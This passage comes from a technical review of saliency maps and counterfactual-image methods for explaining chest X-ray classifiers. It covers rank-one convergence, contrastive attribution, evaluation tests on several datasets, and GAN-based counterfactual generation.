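The theorem describes products of unlimited length, so Sixt and colleagues also tested real networks. They used the $z^+$ rule on VGG-16 to draw one map for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. After they rescaled both maps to values between 0 and 1, the sum of the absolute differences between them (the L1 norm) was 0.000371.

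They then compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class on 200 ImageNet photographs, using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures. The methods affected by convergence scored very close to 1. The others scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so their maps changed with the class but still shared a good deal of structure. They also replaced the relevance at the last layer with random vectors. For most of the modified methods, two such vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 by the time they reached the image.

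Plain gradients and DeepLIFT avoid this problem. Plain gradients are also products of matrices, but these matrices contain negative entries, so the columns aren't confined to a shrinking cone. DeepLIFT propagates the differences between an image and a reference image, such as a blurred copy, and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other at each layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as the affected methods do.

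The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP, because none of them passes relevance back through a long chain of non-negative matrices. Singla and colleagues used a chest film to illustrate the overlap between maps for cardiomegaly and effusion. The theorem may explain why relevance propagation produced similar maps for that film, depending on the rule they chose, but it can't explain the similar maps from Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

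All these measurements come from natural images, and none of the networks was a DenseNet. The mathematics doesn't depend on the kind of image, but the speed of convergence depends on the architecture and the trained weights. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed partly because most photographs in the standard datasets show only one kind of object, so nobody had a reason to compare maps for two classes. They also think it may do little harm in tasks such as detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, where the disease affects the whole brain and the images contain no conflicting evidence. A chest film with several findings doesn't meet those conditions.

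### A second explanation: maps that resemble the image

The rank-one theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero and so isn't a simple product of matrices. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain both methods by arguing that rules which filter out negative terms during the backward pass gradually turn the map into a copy of the input.

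In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, a hidden unit is active only if its weight vector points within 90 degrees of the input $x$. Guided backpropagation adds up the weight vectors of active units, keeping only those with positive coefficients. If the weight vectors are spread evenly over all directions, their components perpendicular to $x$ cancel, and the sum points along $x$. An ordinary gradient also includes negative coefficients, which destroy this alignment. Zheng and colleagues prove that with enough hidden units the map approaches a scaled copy of $x$. For deeper networks, they show that good alignment at one layer helps alignment at the layer below, assuming the hidden weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another.

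An earlier theory of guided backpropagation assumed that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, but Zheng and colleagues assume only that the distribution has no preferred direction. They tested this on VGG-16 by drawing its weights in three ways. Weights spread evenly over a ring, which have no preferred direction but are not Gaussian, gave about as much alignment as Gaussian weights. Weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, which have preferred directions, gave much less.

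Trained weights don't meet these assumptions well, so the alignment is weaker in a trained network, and the maps lose the background and keep mainly the edges of the object. The analysis still suggests why the target class would matter so little. Choosing another class changes only the vector at the start of the backward pass, while most of the map comes from the image and from which units are active. But Zheng and colleagues were explaining why maps change little when random weights replace trained ones. They didn't compare maps for two classes, so applying their explanation to class insensitivity is an inference.

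Zheng and colleagues also present an experiment against the rank-one explanation. If the upper layers had no influence on the map, any change to their weights should leave it intact. Replacing those weights with random values did leave the maps largely as they were, but setting most of them to zero removed much of the maps' content. This doesn't settle the question, because deleting most of the weights can create columns that are zero or don't overlap, and the rank-one theorem excludes both. Sixt and colleagues regard the maps as unfaithful to the decision, while Zheng and colleagues see them as a record of the input information that the network used. On either interpretation, the maps are poorly suited to telling two diseases apart.

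### Signed maps and contrasts between classes

The simplest repair is to keep the sign, by leaving out the final ReLU of Grad-CAM or the absolute value in a gradient map, and to draw evidence for and against a finding in two colors. This needs no retraining or extra computation. It makes the raised diaphragm visible again in the example with atelectasis and consolidation, but it doesn't change the maps in the example with effusion and edema, because all the weights there are positive.

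Other methods compare classes directly. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, noticed that relevance propagation gave the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" on a photograph that showed both animals. Their contrastive version computes a second map for all the other classes together and subtracts it. The resulting map for "zebra" highlighted only the zebra. Sixt and colleagues object that this does not remove the cause, because the two maps are still almost identical before the subtraction and the result is the small difference between them.

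A cleaner approach is to explain the difference between two class scores from the start. Finer-CAM replaces the Grad-CAM weight of each feature map with

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison, by default 0.6. The subtraction takes place before the ReLU, so the result differs from the difference between two finished maps. On photographs of birds and cars, the contrast moved the highlighted area toward distinguishing details, such as the wings of the grosbeak. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and recorded how much more the probability of the correct class fell than that of the most similar one. On a set of 525 bird species, the gap grew from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM, a consistent but modest gain.

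Williamson and colleagues propose CASE, a method that removes only the evidence the target class shares with the classes most often confused with it. It subtracts the component of the target class's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of those other classes. CASE was the only method that passed their overlap test on all four networks, partly because it removes shared evidence before the test measures overlap. The regions it marked mattered about as much to the classifier as those marked by other methods, except on one network, where two variants of Grad-CAM did better.

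The meaning of contrast is also less obvious in a multi-label classifier than in one that picks a single class, where the probabilities compete and contrast is already part of the decision. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) uses this competition in two-class problems. It subtracts the map for the wrong class from the map for the right one, because the difference between the scores decides the label. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) explains that starting the backward pass from the final probability instead of the class score is enough to give a weighted contrast with all the other classes.

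A chest X-ray classifier computes the probability of each finding from that finding's score alone. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial x_{ij}}=p^c(1-p^c)\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a constant, so starting from the probability adds no contrast. A map of the difference between the effusion score and the edema score is still possible. It shows why the classifier leans more toward effusion than toward edema, but the classifier never makes that comparison and may well report both. Williamson and colleagues leave multi-label classification to future work. Their way of choosing competitors, which counts how often a model mistakes one class for another, also assumes that each image has a single correct class.

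### What contrast can recover in the worked example

In the second version of the example, the haze is strongest in the upper right corner. Subtracting the edema map from the effusion map gives 3.2 in the lower left, −3.2 in the upper right and −0.8 in the lower right. The result clearly shows that the evidence for effusion is in the lower left and most of the evidence for edema is in the upper right. Contrast works well here because the two findings are in different places.

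In the original version, both features are strongest in the lower left corner. The following table shows the maps after the final ReLU, without the upper two cells, which are always zero.

| Method | Effusion (left, right) | Edema (left, right) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.8, 0.2 | 4.8, 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Score difference, γ = 0.6 | 1.92, 0 | 1.92, 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Score difference, γ = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.8 | Undefined, one map is empty |
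| CASE | 2.95, 0 | 2.95, 0.92 | 0.95 |

Full subtraction sets the lower left cell to zero, although it holds most of the evidence for both findings. The effusion map is then empty, even though deleting the meniscus would reverse the decision on effusion. This happens because the meniscus contributes +3.2 to the difference between the scores and the haze contributes −3.2, and the two cancel in a map that gives each cell only one number. The milder methods keep the cell for both findings, so the maps look much as they did before. Contrast can therefore separate findings that appear in different places, but not findings that look different in the same place.

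Fantozzi, Fantozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Analysis in XAI for Multi-Class Classification of Oral Lesions*, contrasted the saliency maps for different classes on photographs of the mouth. They trained a classifier on 224 images in four classes, from normal tissue to cancer. In one case, the LIME maps for the four classes shared most areas, and some marked black bands at the edges of the photograph as relevant. The researchers weighted the maps by the class probabilities and summed the differences between every pair. The combined map highlighted the lesion and left out the bands. However, it doesn't show which class each area supports, and the evidence consists of two example images.

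DiffCAM takes its contrast from other images instead of other classes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare the film with a reference group, for instance films of healthy patients. Let $z$ be the list of averaged feature maps for the film, and $\hat\mu$ the mean of such lists over the group. The weights for the map are then

$$w^*=S_v^{-1}\,(z-\hat\mu)$$

where $S_v$ is a matrix that records how the features vary within the group. A feature gets a large weight if the film differs from the group in it and the group itself varies little. A small constant added to the diagonal of $S_v$ keeps the inversion stable. The map is again the weighted sum of the feature maps, with $w^*$ in place of the class weights.

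To tell diseases apart, one could choose a reference group that has one finding but not the other. In the original example, the film's averages are 1 for the meniscus and 1.25 for the haze. Suppose that reference films with edema alone have averages of 0 and 1.25, and that both features vary equally and independently. DiffCAM then gives all the weight to the meniscus. With a reference group that has effusion alone, with averages of 1 and 0, it gives all the weight to the haze. Both choices are correct. But the maps show only where each feature is, and they come out nearly the same, with values of (4, 0) and (5, 1.25) in the two lower cells and a cosine similarity of 0.97.

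DiffCAM's formula doesn't include the class weights, so the map shows how a film differs from the reference films in the network's features, whether or not the classifier uses that difference. If the film shows a pacemaker and the reference films don't, the map may highlight the pacemaker even if it has no effect on the class score. On two chest X-ray datasets, Li and colleagues found that DiffCAM located pneumonia and pneumothorax (air in the pleural space) somewhat better than Grad-CAM. Each classifier had only one disease to detect, so these experiments didn't test whether the method can tell one disease from another.

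## What tests on chest X-ray models have measured

One way to test whether saliency maps can tell two diseases apart is to draw the maps for both on the same image and measure how much they overlap. Williamson and colleagues used this method on everyday photographs in June 2025, comparing the maps for the classes that a network ranked first and second. Grad-CAM failed their test on three of four networks. Tests on chest X-ray models have instead mostly compared the maps for one finding on several films, or a map with a radiologist's marking of the finding.

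### Comparing two maps on one image

For each network, Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They kept only the images the network had classified correctly. A method passes only if the median overlap between the top 5% of pixels in its two maps is below one half.

Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of their top pixels by chance. A method could pass with nine times that overlap, so Grad-CAM's failures are stronger evidence against it. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the p-value was 1, meaning the typical overlap was above one half. On ConvNeXt it was 0.87, which is inconclusive. Williamson and colleagues call the maps "nearly identical", but the test doesn't support a claim that strong. On a 7-by-7 grid, 5% of the image is about two and a half cells, so for Grad-CAM the test mainly checks whether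 the two maps peak in the same place.

A version of this test for chest X-rays would need an extra step, because two findings can share a location. One could take X-rays on which radiologists had drawn a box around each of two findings, then compare the overlap of the two saliency maps with the overlap of the boxes. If the maps coincide but the boxes lie apart, shared location can't explain the similarity of the maps. The VinDr-CXR dataset includes the boxes needed for this test.

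Comparisons on chest X-rays have been less systematic. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, report that existing explanations tend to highlight similar regions for all classes, sometimes even for a finding that the X-ray doesn't show. They illustrate this with example images but don't quantify the overlap.

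*PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, to films with confirmed findings from 14 classes. On side views, the maps for effusion correctly centered on the costophrenic angle. For less common labels, such as pneumonia and lung lesion, the maps extended into areas where the film showed other diseases. The paper attributes this to the imbalance between common and rare labels in training. But the maps could also be accurate if the classifier uses one disease as evidence for another.

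### The grid test

Sun and colleagues also ran a test that produces a number. For each finding, they took one film that shows it and three that don't, and arranged the four saliency maps for that finding in a two-by-two grid. The class sensitivity score is the share of all attribution in the grid that falls on the film with the finding:

$$s=\frac{a_+}{a_+ + a_1+a_2+a_3}$$

Here $a_+$ is the total attribution on the positive film, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the totals on the three negative ones. A method scores 1 if it assigns no attribution to the negative films, and 0.25 if it gives every film the same total.

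Sun and colleagues tested five findings in each of three datasets and averaged the score over 200 grids per finding. They used the five CheXpert findings described earlier and the five VinDr-CXR findings with the most examples, which include an enlarged aorta and thickening of the pleura. The classifier was a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network. The last row of the table gives its mean area under the ROC curve (AUC).

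| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.193 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.318 | 0.303 | 0.173 |
| LIME | 0.235 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| SHAP | 0.475 | 0.412 | 0.371 |
| AUC of the classifier | 0.773 | 0.745 | 0.899 |

LIME scored close to 0.25 on all three datasets, so its maps for a finding were about as strong on films without the finding as on films with it. SHAP did clearly better, and its CheXpert score corresponds to a positive film having 2.7 times the attribution of an average negative one. Grad-CAM scored below 0.25 on all three, and its CheXpert score corresponds to a positive film having half the attribution of an average negative one.

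Grad-CAM's result is odd, because a method that ignored the finding completely should score around 0.25. It is odder still given how Grad-CAM works. In a network that averages its feature maps before the last layer, as a ResNet50 does, the values of the map before the final ReLU add up to

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}=y^c-b^c$$

with the same symbols as before. The total attribution is therefore the class score minus a constant. This classifier usually gives a higher class score to films with the finding, so their maps should also have higher totals.

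The final ReLU and the rescaling of the maps could reverse this. After the ReLU, a negative film with strong evidence both for and against the finding still gets a bright map. Rescaling could matter even more. Suppose the software scales every map so that its peak is 1. The positive film's map is a compact patch whose values sum to 10, while each negative film's map is diffuse and sums to 20. The score is then 10/70, about 0.143, the same as Grad-CAM's on CheXpert. Sun and colleagues don't say how they scaled the maps or treated negative values, so Grad-CAM's low scores may partly reflect the scaling.

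The classifier's mistakes also lower the maps' scores. On CheXpert, an AUC of 0.773 means that in almost a quarter of pairs, the film without the finding gets the higher class score. In those pairs, a faithful map should be brighter on the film without the finding. But these mistakes can't explain the differences between datasets, because SHAP and guided backpropagation have their lowest scores on VinDr-CXR, where the classifier is much better than on the other two.

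A more basic limitation is that the grid test compares maps of several films for one finding, while a doctor who wants to tell effusion from edema has to compare two maps of one film. The two comparisons can give opposite results. For example, a method that ignores the target class and marks anything abnormal might give the positive film a total of 3 and three healthy films a total of 1 each. It would score 3/6 = 0.5, more than SHAP on any of the datasets, but its maps for effusion and edema on the same film would be identical. Conversely, a method could separate all the findings on a film perfectly and still score 0.25 if the software rescaled each map to the same total.

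The scores are therefore only indirect evidence about class insensitivity, but they do show that for most of these methods the amount of attribution does not reliably indicate whether a finding is present. Sun and colleagues ran the test while introducing their own classifier, Attri-Net, which had the highest score on every dataset. Its training explicitly penalized attribution on films without the finding, so it was optimized for something close to what the test rewards.

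### How well maps locate a finding

Other studies compare saliency maps with radiologists' markings of the finding. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 films with outlines for pneumothorax and one of 14,863 with boxes for pneumonia. They trained a separate classifier for each disease. To score a map, they treated each pixel's brightness as a prediction that the pixel belongs to the diseased area, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores close to the fraction of the image that is diseased.

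They compared the maps with two references. One was a network trained to locate the disease directly, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. The other was the average of all the radiologists' markings in the training and validation sets, which was the same for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
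| Average marking | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels, was the only method to beat the average marking. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM did about as well as the average marking, and four of the other methods did significantly worse. For pneumonia, the seven methods other than XRAI all scored lower than the average marking. A map that covers the usual site of a disease can therefore look quite accurate without containing any information about the patient.

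Arun and colleagues then replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A network with only random weights contains no information about the disease, so its maps should differ from those of the trained network. A method passed if its maps from the two networks were less similar than maps from different films were on average. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both datasets. XRAI, which was the best method at locating disease, failed on both. Two of the methods located pneumonia better with random weights than with trained ones.

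It is surprising that guided backpropagation passed, because its maps of ordinary photographs change little when random weights replace trained ones. The threshold, which is the average similarity between maps from different films, may explain the difference. Chest X-rays look much alike across patients, so this average can be high, making it easier for the similarity between maps from the trained and randomized models to fall below it.

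Maps for the same disease also varied between training runs. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps by structural similarity. For pneumothorax, similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, to 0.643 for XRAI. Two separately trained U-Nets reached 0.976. Some of this variation may occur because the two networks learned to use different evidence. A difference between two maps therefore doesn't necessarily come from a difference between diseases.

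### Whether the map or the classifier is at fault

A map can miss a finding because the method is inaccurate, or because it accurately shows that the classifier was using something else. *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* (Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for the second possibility. It compares maps for a DenseNet-121 that predicts the eight diseases in ChestX-ray8 with the dataset's bounding boxes. The measure is intersection over union, which is the area the map and box share divided by the total area they cover together.

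The mean over all the diseases was 0.114 for plain gradients, 0.077 for Grad-CAM, 0.076 for integrated gradients and 0.025 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Khakzar and colleagues' own method had the best result, 0.189. If the map and the box are the same size, 0.077 means that they share about a seventh of their area, and 0.189 means about a third.

Their method adds noise to the feature maps inside the network:

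$$Z=\lambda F+(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $F$ stands for the feature maps, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and the mask $\lambda$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of $F$. An optimizer searches for the mask that lets through as little information as possible while preserving the prediction. The entries where $\lambda$ stays high make up the saliency map. The best-scoring version computes these maps at three depths of the network and keeps only the area that all three mark. The result is much finer than a Grad-CAM map, which probably explains part of this version's lead, since a coarse blob scores badly on a small box even when it is in the right place.

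In another experiment, Khakzar and colleagues applied the same explanation method to two classifiers. They trained one with the ordinary loss and the other with a loss that gives more weight to positive labels, to compensate for the rarity of most diseases. The two performed almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.790 and 0.788, but the mean overlap between maps and boxes was 0.024 for the first and 0.065 for the second. For effusion, it rose from 0.004 to 0.032. The overlap was still poor, but the increase suggests that the first network relied more on evidence outside the boxes, a difference that the AUCs did not reveal.

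*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that cuts the X-ray into 64 square patches, computes a class score for each patch separately and averages the scores. The map of patch scores therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the final score. On CheXpert, the classifier performed about as well as an ordinary network of the same type, with an AUC of 0.907 compared with 0.908.

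They tested the patch scores and Grad-CAM on CheXlocalize, a set of CheXpert films on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. The hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point lies inside the outline, was 0.485 for the patch scores and 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. Radiologists who mark such films independently also disagree somewhat, but heatmaps generally locate findings less accurately than they do, especially when the findings are small or irregularly shaped.

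The figure of 0.485 is informative because a breakdown of the score accurately shows which patches raised it. In about half the cases, the strongest evidence for a finding lay outside the outline. In some of these, the classifier may have missed the finding. In others, it may have used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Wienholt and colleagues mention that earlier networks detected pneumonia using the small "L" and "R" markers that label the patient's left and right sides. They also point out that the right location doesn't prove that an explanation is good. A method that outlines an effusion correctly still explains the decision poorly if the classifier based it on something else.

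### Poor localization and class insensitivity

Localization studies measure whether a map is in the right place, not whether it changes with the target class. Suppose a radiologist's boxes for atelectasis and effusion each cover four cells of a grid and share three. A method that ignores the target class and always returns the atelectasis box scores 1 for atelectasis and 3/5 = 0.6 for effusion. Its mean score of 0.8 is more than four times the best result on ChestX-ray8, even though its maps for the two findings are identical.

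The opposite case is a classifier that detects effusion from a side marker and cardiomegaly from a pacemaker. Accurate maps for the two findings would differ, and both would miss the radiologist's box. They would score zero for localization but still be useful, because they would reveal the shortcuts. So the low scores don't show that maps for different diseases look alike. The study by Arun and colleagues couldn't compare maps for different diseases from the same classifier, because each classifier detected only one disease.

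One experiment by Khakzar and colleagues comes closer to testing class sensitivity. They used X-rays of COVID-19 patients from the BrixIA dataset, in which each lung has three zones and each zone has a severity score from 0 to 3. Their classifier had three outputs, which detect whether an X-ray contains a zone scored 0 or 1, a zone scored 2, or a zone scored 3. Each zone has only one score, so the correct areas for the three outputs never overlap. Grad-CAM's mean overlap with the correct zones was 0.11 for scores of 0 or 1, 0 for a score of 2, and 0.011 for a score of 3. The best method reached 0.171, 0.257 and 0.257.

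Even these better results don't prove that the maps depended on the class. Assuming zones of equal size, a map that covered both lungs regardless of class would score about 0.17 when one of the six zones is correct and 0.33 when two are. Testing whether the maps depended on the class would require comparing the three maps for each film with one another.

### Tests on transformers

Newer medical classifiers often use transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute attention weights that control how much information passes between patches. Developers can display these weights as a heatmap without using gradients. But the network computes attention before the final step that scores each class, so a plain attention map is the same for every class. It can show where a disease is but not which disease the classifier found.

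Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared a transformer's attention maps with Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet on three-dimensional scans. The transformer processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. It builds on DINOv2, a foundation model that learned general visual features from unlabeled photographs. A radiologist with five years of experience rated 150 maps from each model, 50 each for breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI, without knowing which model had produced them.

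The radiologist judged that 37 of the 150 ResNet maps highlighted the right slice and that none pointed to the core of the lesion. Of the transformer's maps, 136 highlighted the right slice and 57 pointed to the core. The gap was largest for the knee, where none of the ResNet maps and 47 of the 50 transformer maps highlighted the right slice. But the ResNet was also a weak classifier for knees, with an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.85 for the transformer, so its maps may have correctly shown that it relied on the wrong part of the scan. The ratings also come from a single radiologist and cover only location.

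In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen studied how the target class affects such maps. They trained the same kind of slice transformer, with a newer version of DINO, to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. For each gradient-based method, they made one map for the target class and one averaged over all three classes. They then ran a deletion test like the one by Singla and colleagues, but with patches instead of pixels. Lower values are again better.

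| Method | Map for the target class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |

Deleting patches in random order gave 0.512. Averaging over the classes removed most of Grad-CAM's advantage over random deletion, so its maps must have differed between classes in ways that affected the classifier's output. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights from all layers with gradients, also did worse after averaging. Averaging barely changed the scores of HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, or of Grad-SAM and GMAR, which weight attention maps by gradients. The maps from these three methods either were nearly the same for every class or differed in ways that had little effect on the result. Two plain attention maps scored 0.407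 and 0.413, about as well as the class-specific maps from HiResCAM and Grad-SAM.

Grad-CAM therefore did respond to the target class on this transformer, unlike on most of the networks in the overlap test. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, which could account for part of the change. The scores also depend on how patches are deleted. Poolpol and colleagues blocked the transformer from using the deleted patches. When they painted the patches black instead, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the 0.355 for random deletion.

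The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them. The three classes also exclude one another, so a map for "malignant" can differ from a map for "no lesion" just because evidence for one counts against the other. The findings in a multi-label classifier don't exclude one another in this way.

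## Counterfactual images and how they are generated for a trained classifier

A counterfactual image is a film altered slightly so that the classifier changes its decision about the target class. A counterfactual for effusion shows the same chest, altered so that the classifier no longer predicts effusion or, if the original film showed none, now predicts it. A reader can compare the two films to see what changed.

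### Requirements

Let $p^c(x)$ be the classifier's probability for finding $c$ on film $x$, and let the classifier report the finding when the probability is above 0.5. A counterfactual image $x'$ must then satisfy

$$\big(p^c(x)-0.5\big)\big(p^c(x')-0.5\big)<0,\qquad d(x,x')<t$$

The first condition requires the two probabilities to be on opposite sides of the threshold. The second requires the distance $d$ between the images to be below a limit $t$. The distance can be a sum of differences in pixel brightness or a measure such as LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to the two images. LPIPS agrees better with human judgments of similarity than pixel differences do. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, count a counterfactual as successful if it meets essentially these two conditions.

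Two further requirements are harder to write as formulas. The image should look like a real scan, and it should keep the patient's other features, such as the shape of the ribs or a pacemaker. Otherwise a reader can't tell which of the many differences reversed the decision.

An image can meet all four requirements and still explain nothing. For example, an adversarial attack can reverse a classifier's decision by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. The result is close to the original, looks real and keeps every visible feature of the patient. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore ask in *MiMICRI* for counterfactuals that are meaningful as well as minimal and plausible, so that a person can see and interpret the change.

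Many different images can meet the requirements for the same X-ray. In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) warn that searching among these images can alter irrelevant features, especially when the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. The requirements can also conflict. An effusion hides the base of the lung, so a method that removes the fluid has to invent the lung behind it.

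### "Effusion or not" and "effusion rather than edema"

A doctor might ask why the classifier reported effusion at all, or why it reported effusion rather than edema. A counterfactual image answers the first question if the predicted probability of effusion falls below 0.5, regardless of the probability of edema. It answers the second only if the probability of edema also rises above 0.5. These questions are separate in a multi-label classifier because the probability of effusion can fall without the probability of any other disease rising.

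All the methods in this section answer questions of the first kind. They can still help a reader tell two findings apart, such as effusion and edema, by comparing the counterfactual for each. This works best if the effusion counterfactual leaves the probability of edema roughly unchanged. Otherwise the change might remove both findings, as deleting the whole lower left corner does in the worked example.

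### Training a generator on the classifier's output

Singla and colleagues train a neural network to produce the counterfactuals. It takes a film $x$ and a desired probability $q$, and returns a film that the classifier should rate at $q$:

$$x_q = G(E(x),\,q)$$

The encoder $E$ compresses the film into a list of numbers, its latent code. The generator $G$ turns this code and the desired probability $q$ into a new film. Raising $q$ in steps from 0 to 1 produces a series of films in which the finding gradually appears.

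The generator is a conditional GAN. In a GAN, or generative adversarial network, a second network called the discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to fool it. "Conditional" means that the generator also receives an instruction, which here is the desired probability. Singla and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and train on 2,500 to 3,000 real films per bin, sorted by the classifier's own predictions. Three losses guide the training:

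$$\min_{E,G}\;\max_{D}\;\;\lambda_1 L_{\text{real}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{rec}}$$

The constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the balance between them.

The realism loss $L_{\text{real}}$ comes from the discriminator $D$. It penalizes films that don't look like X-rays and films that look real but don't resemble those in the requested bin.

The classifier loss $L_{\text{class}}$ grows as the classifier's probability for the new film moves away from $q$. The classifier stays fixed, but training the generator requires the classifier's gradients, so the method doesn't work on a system that returns only a prediction. The loss covers only the target class, so a generator for effusion can also change the probability of edema.

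The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ protects the patient's anatomy and devices. For a film $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, it is

$$L_{\text{rec}}(x,\hat{x})=\sum_j \frac{\sum_i S_{ji}\,|x_i-\hat{x}_i|}{\sum_i S_{ji}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(O(x)\,\|\,O(\hat{x})\big)$$

$x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. A separate segmentation network provides $S_{ji}$, which marks whether that pixel belongs to region $j$, such as the heart or a lung. The first term averages the error within each region before adding up the averages, so a small region counts as much as a large one. In the second term, $O$ contains an object detector's probabilities for devices such as pacemakers, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much these probabilities differ between the two films.

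Singla and colleagues apply this loss in two situations. If $q$ equals the classifier's current probability, the generator should return the film unchanged. If $q$ is different, they feed the counterfactual back into the generator with the original probability, which should restore the original film. The counterfactual stays similar to the original because it has to retain enough information about the patient for the generator to restore the film. No term compares the two images directly.

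After training, generating a counterfactual for a new X-ray takes only one pass through the networks. But each finding needs its own generator, so Singla and colleagues trained three, for cardiomegaly, effusion and edema.

### Results on MIMIC-CXR

The classifier in these experiments was a DenseNet-121 trained on 198,000 frontal films from MIMIC-CXR. Singla and colleagues took films that it scored below 0.2 or above 0.8, and used their generator to produce versions meant to score at the opposite extreme. They compared the generator with xGEM, which moves through the latent space of a generative model step by step until the classifier's decision changes, and CycleGAN, which learns to translate films between two groups, such as normal and abnormal, without using the classifier.

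Validity is the share of counterfactual images that change the classifier's decision as intended. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real films, and lower values mean more realistic images. The table scales FID so that CycleGAN's value is 1. In each pair of values, the first is for negative films turned positive, and the second is for positive films turned negative.

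| | Singla and colleagues | xGEM | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Validity, effusion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Validity, edema | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| FID, cardiomegaly | 4.3, 2.4 | 12.5, 5.6 | 1, 1 |
| FID, effusion | 3.7, 3.4 | 9.2, 10.1 | 1, 1 |
| FID, edema | 1.9, 1.3 | 5.0, 3.5 | 1, 1 |

The new generator clearly outperforms xGEM in validity only for edema. On the other two findings, its advantage is realism. CycleGAN made the most realistic images but reversed the classifier's decision only about half the time. Part of its realism comes from changing very little, and radiology residents often saw no difference in its images. Realism therefore has to be judged together with validity, since an unchanged film would look perfectly realistic without reversing the decision.

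The validity score counts a counterfactual only if the probability changes by more than 0.8, so a film rated 0.1 has to end above 0.9. Any change that large also crosses 0.5, so CycleGAN's validity could be higher, but not lower, if crossing 0.5 were enough.

The counterfactuals preserved the patient's devices less reliably. When the detector had found a pacemaker in the original film, it found one again in the counterfactual 52% of the time. For other hardware, the rate was 63%. Without the special reconstruction loss, the rates were 40% and 32%. Singla and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the detector, which is only about 80% accurate, but they acknowledge that small wires can disappear. The images are only 256 by 256 pixels, which makes fine details hard to preserve or check.

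In the deletion test, their difference maps had a smaller average area under the curve than the saliency maps, so they located important regions at least as well.

### Measuring what changed

A counterfactual is a complete X-ray image, so a program can take the same measurements on it as on the original. Singla and colleagues did this for cardiomegaly and effusion. For cardiomegaly, they used a segmentation network to outline the heart and lungs on both images and measured the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest cavity. For effusion, they used an object detector to score how healthy the costophrenic recess looked, from low for a blunted corner to high for a sharp one.

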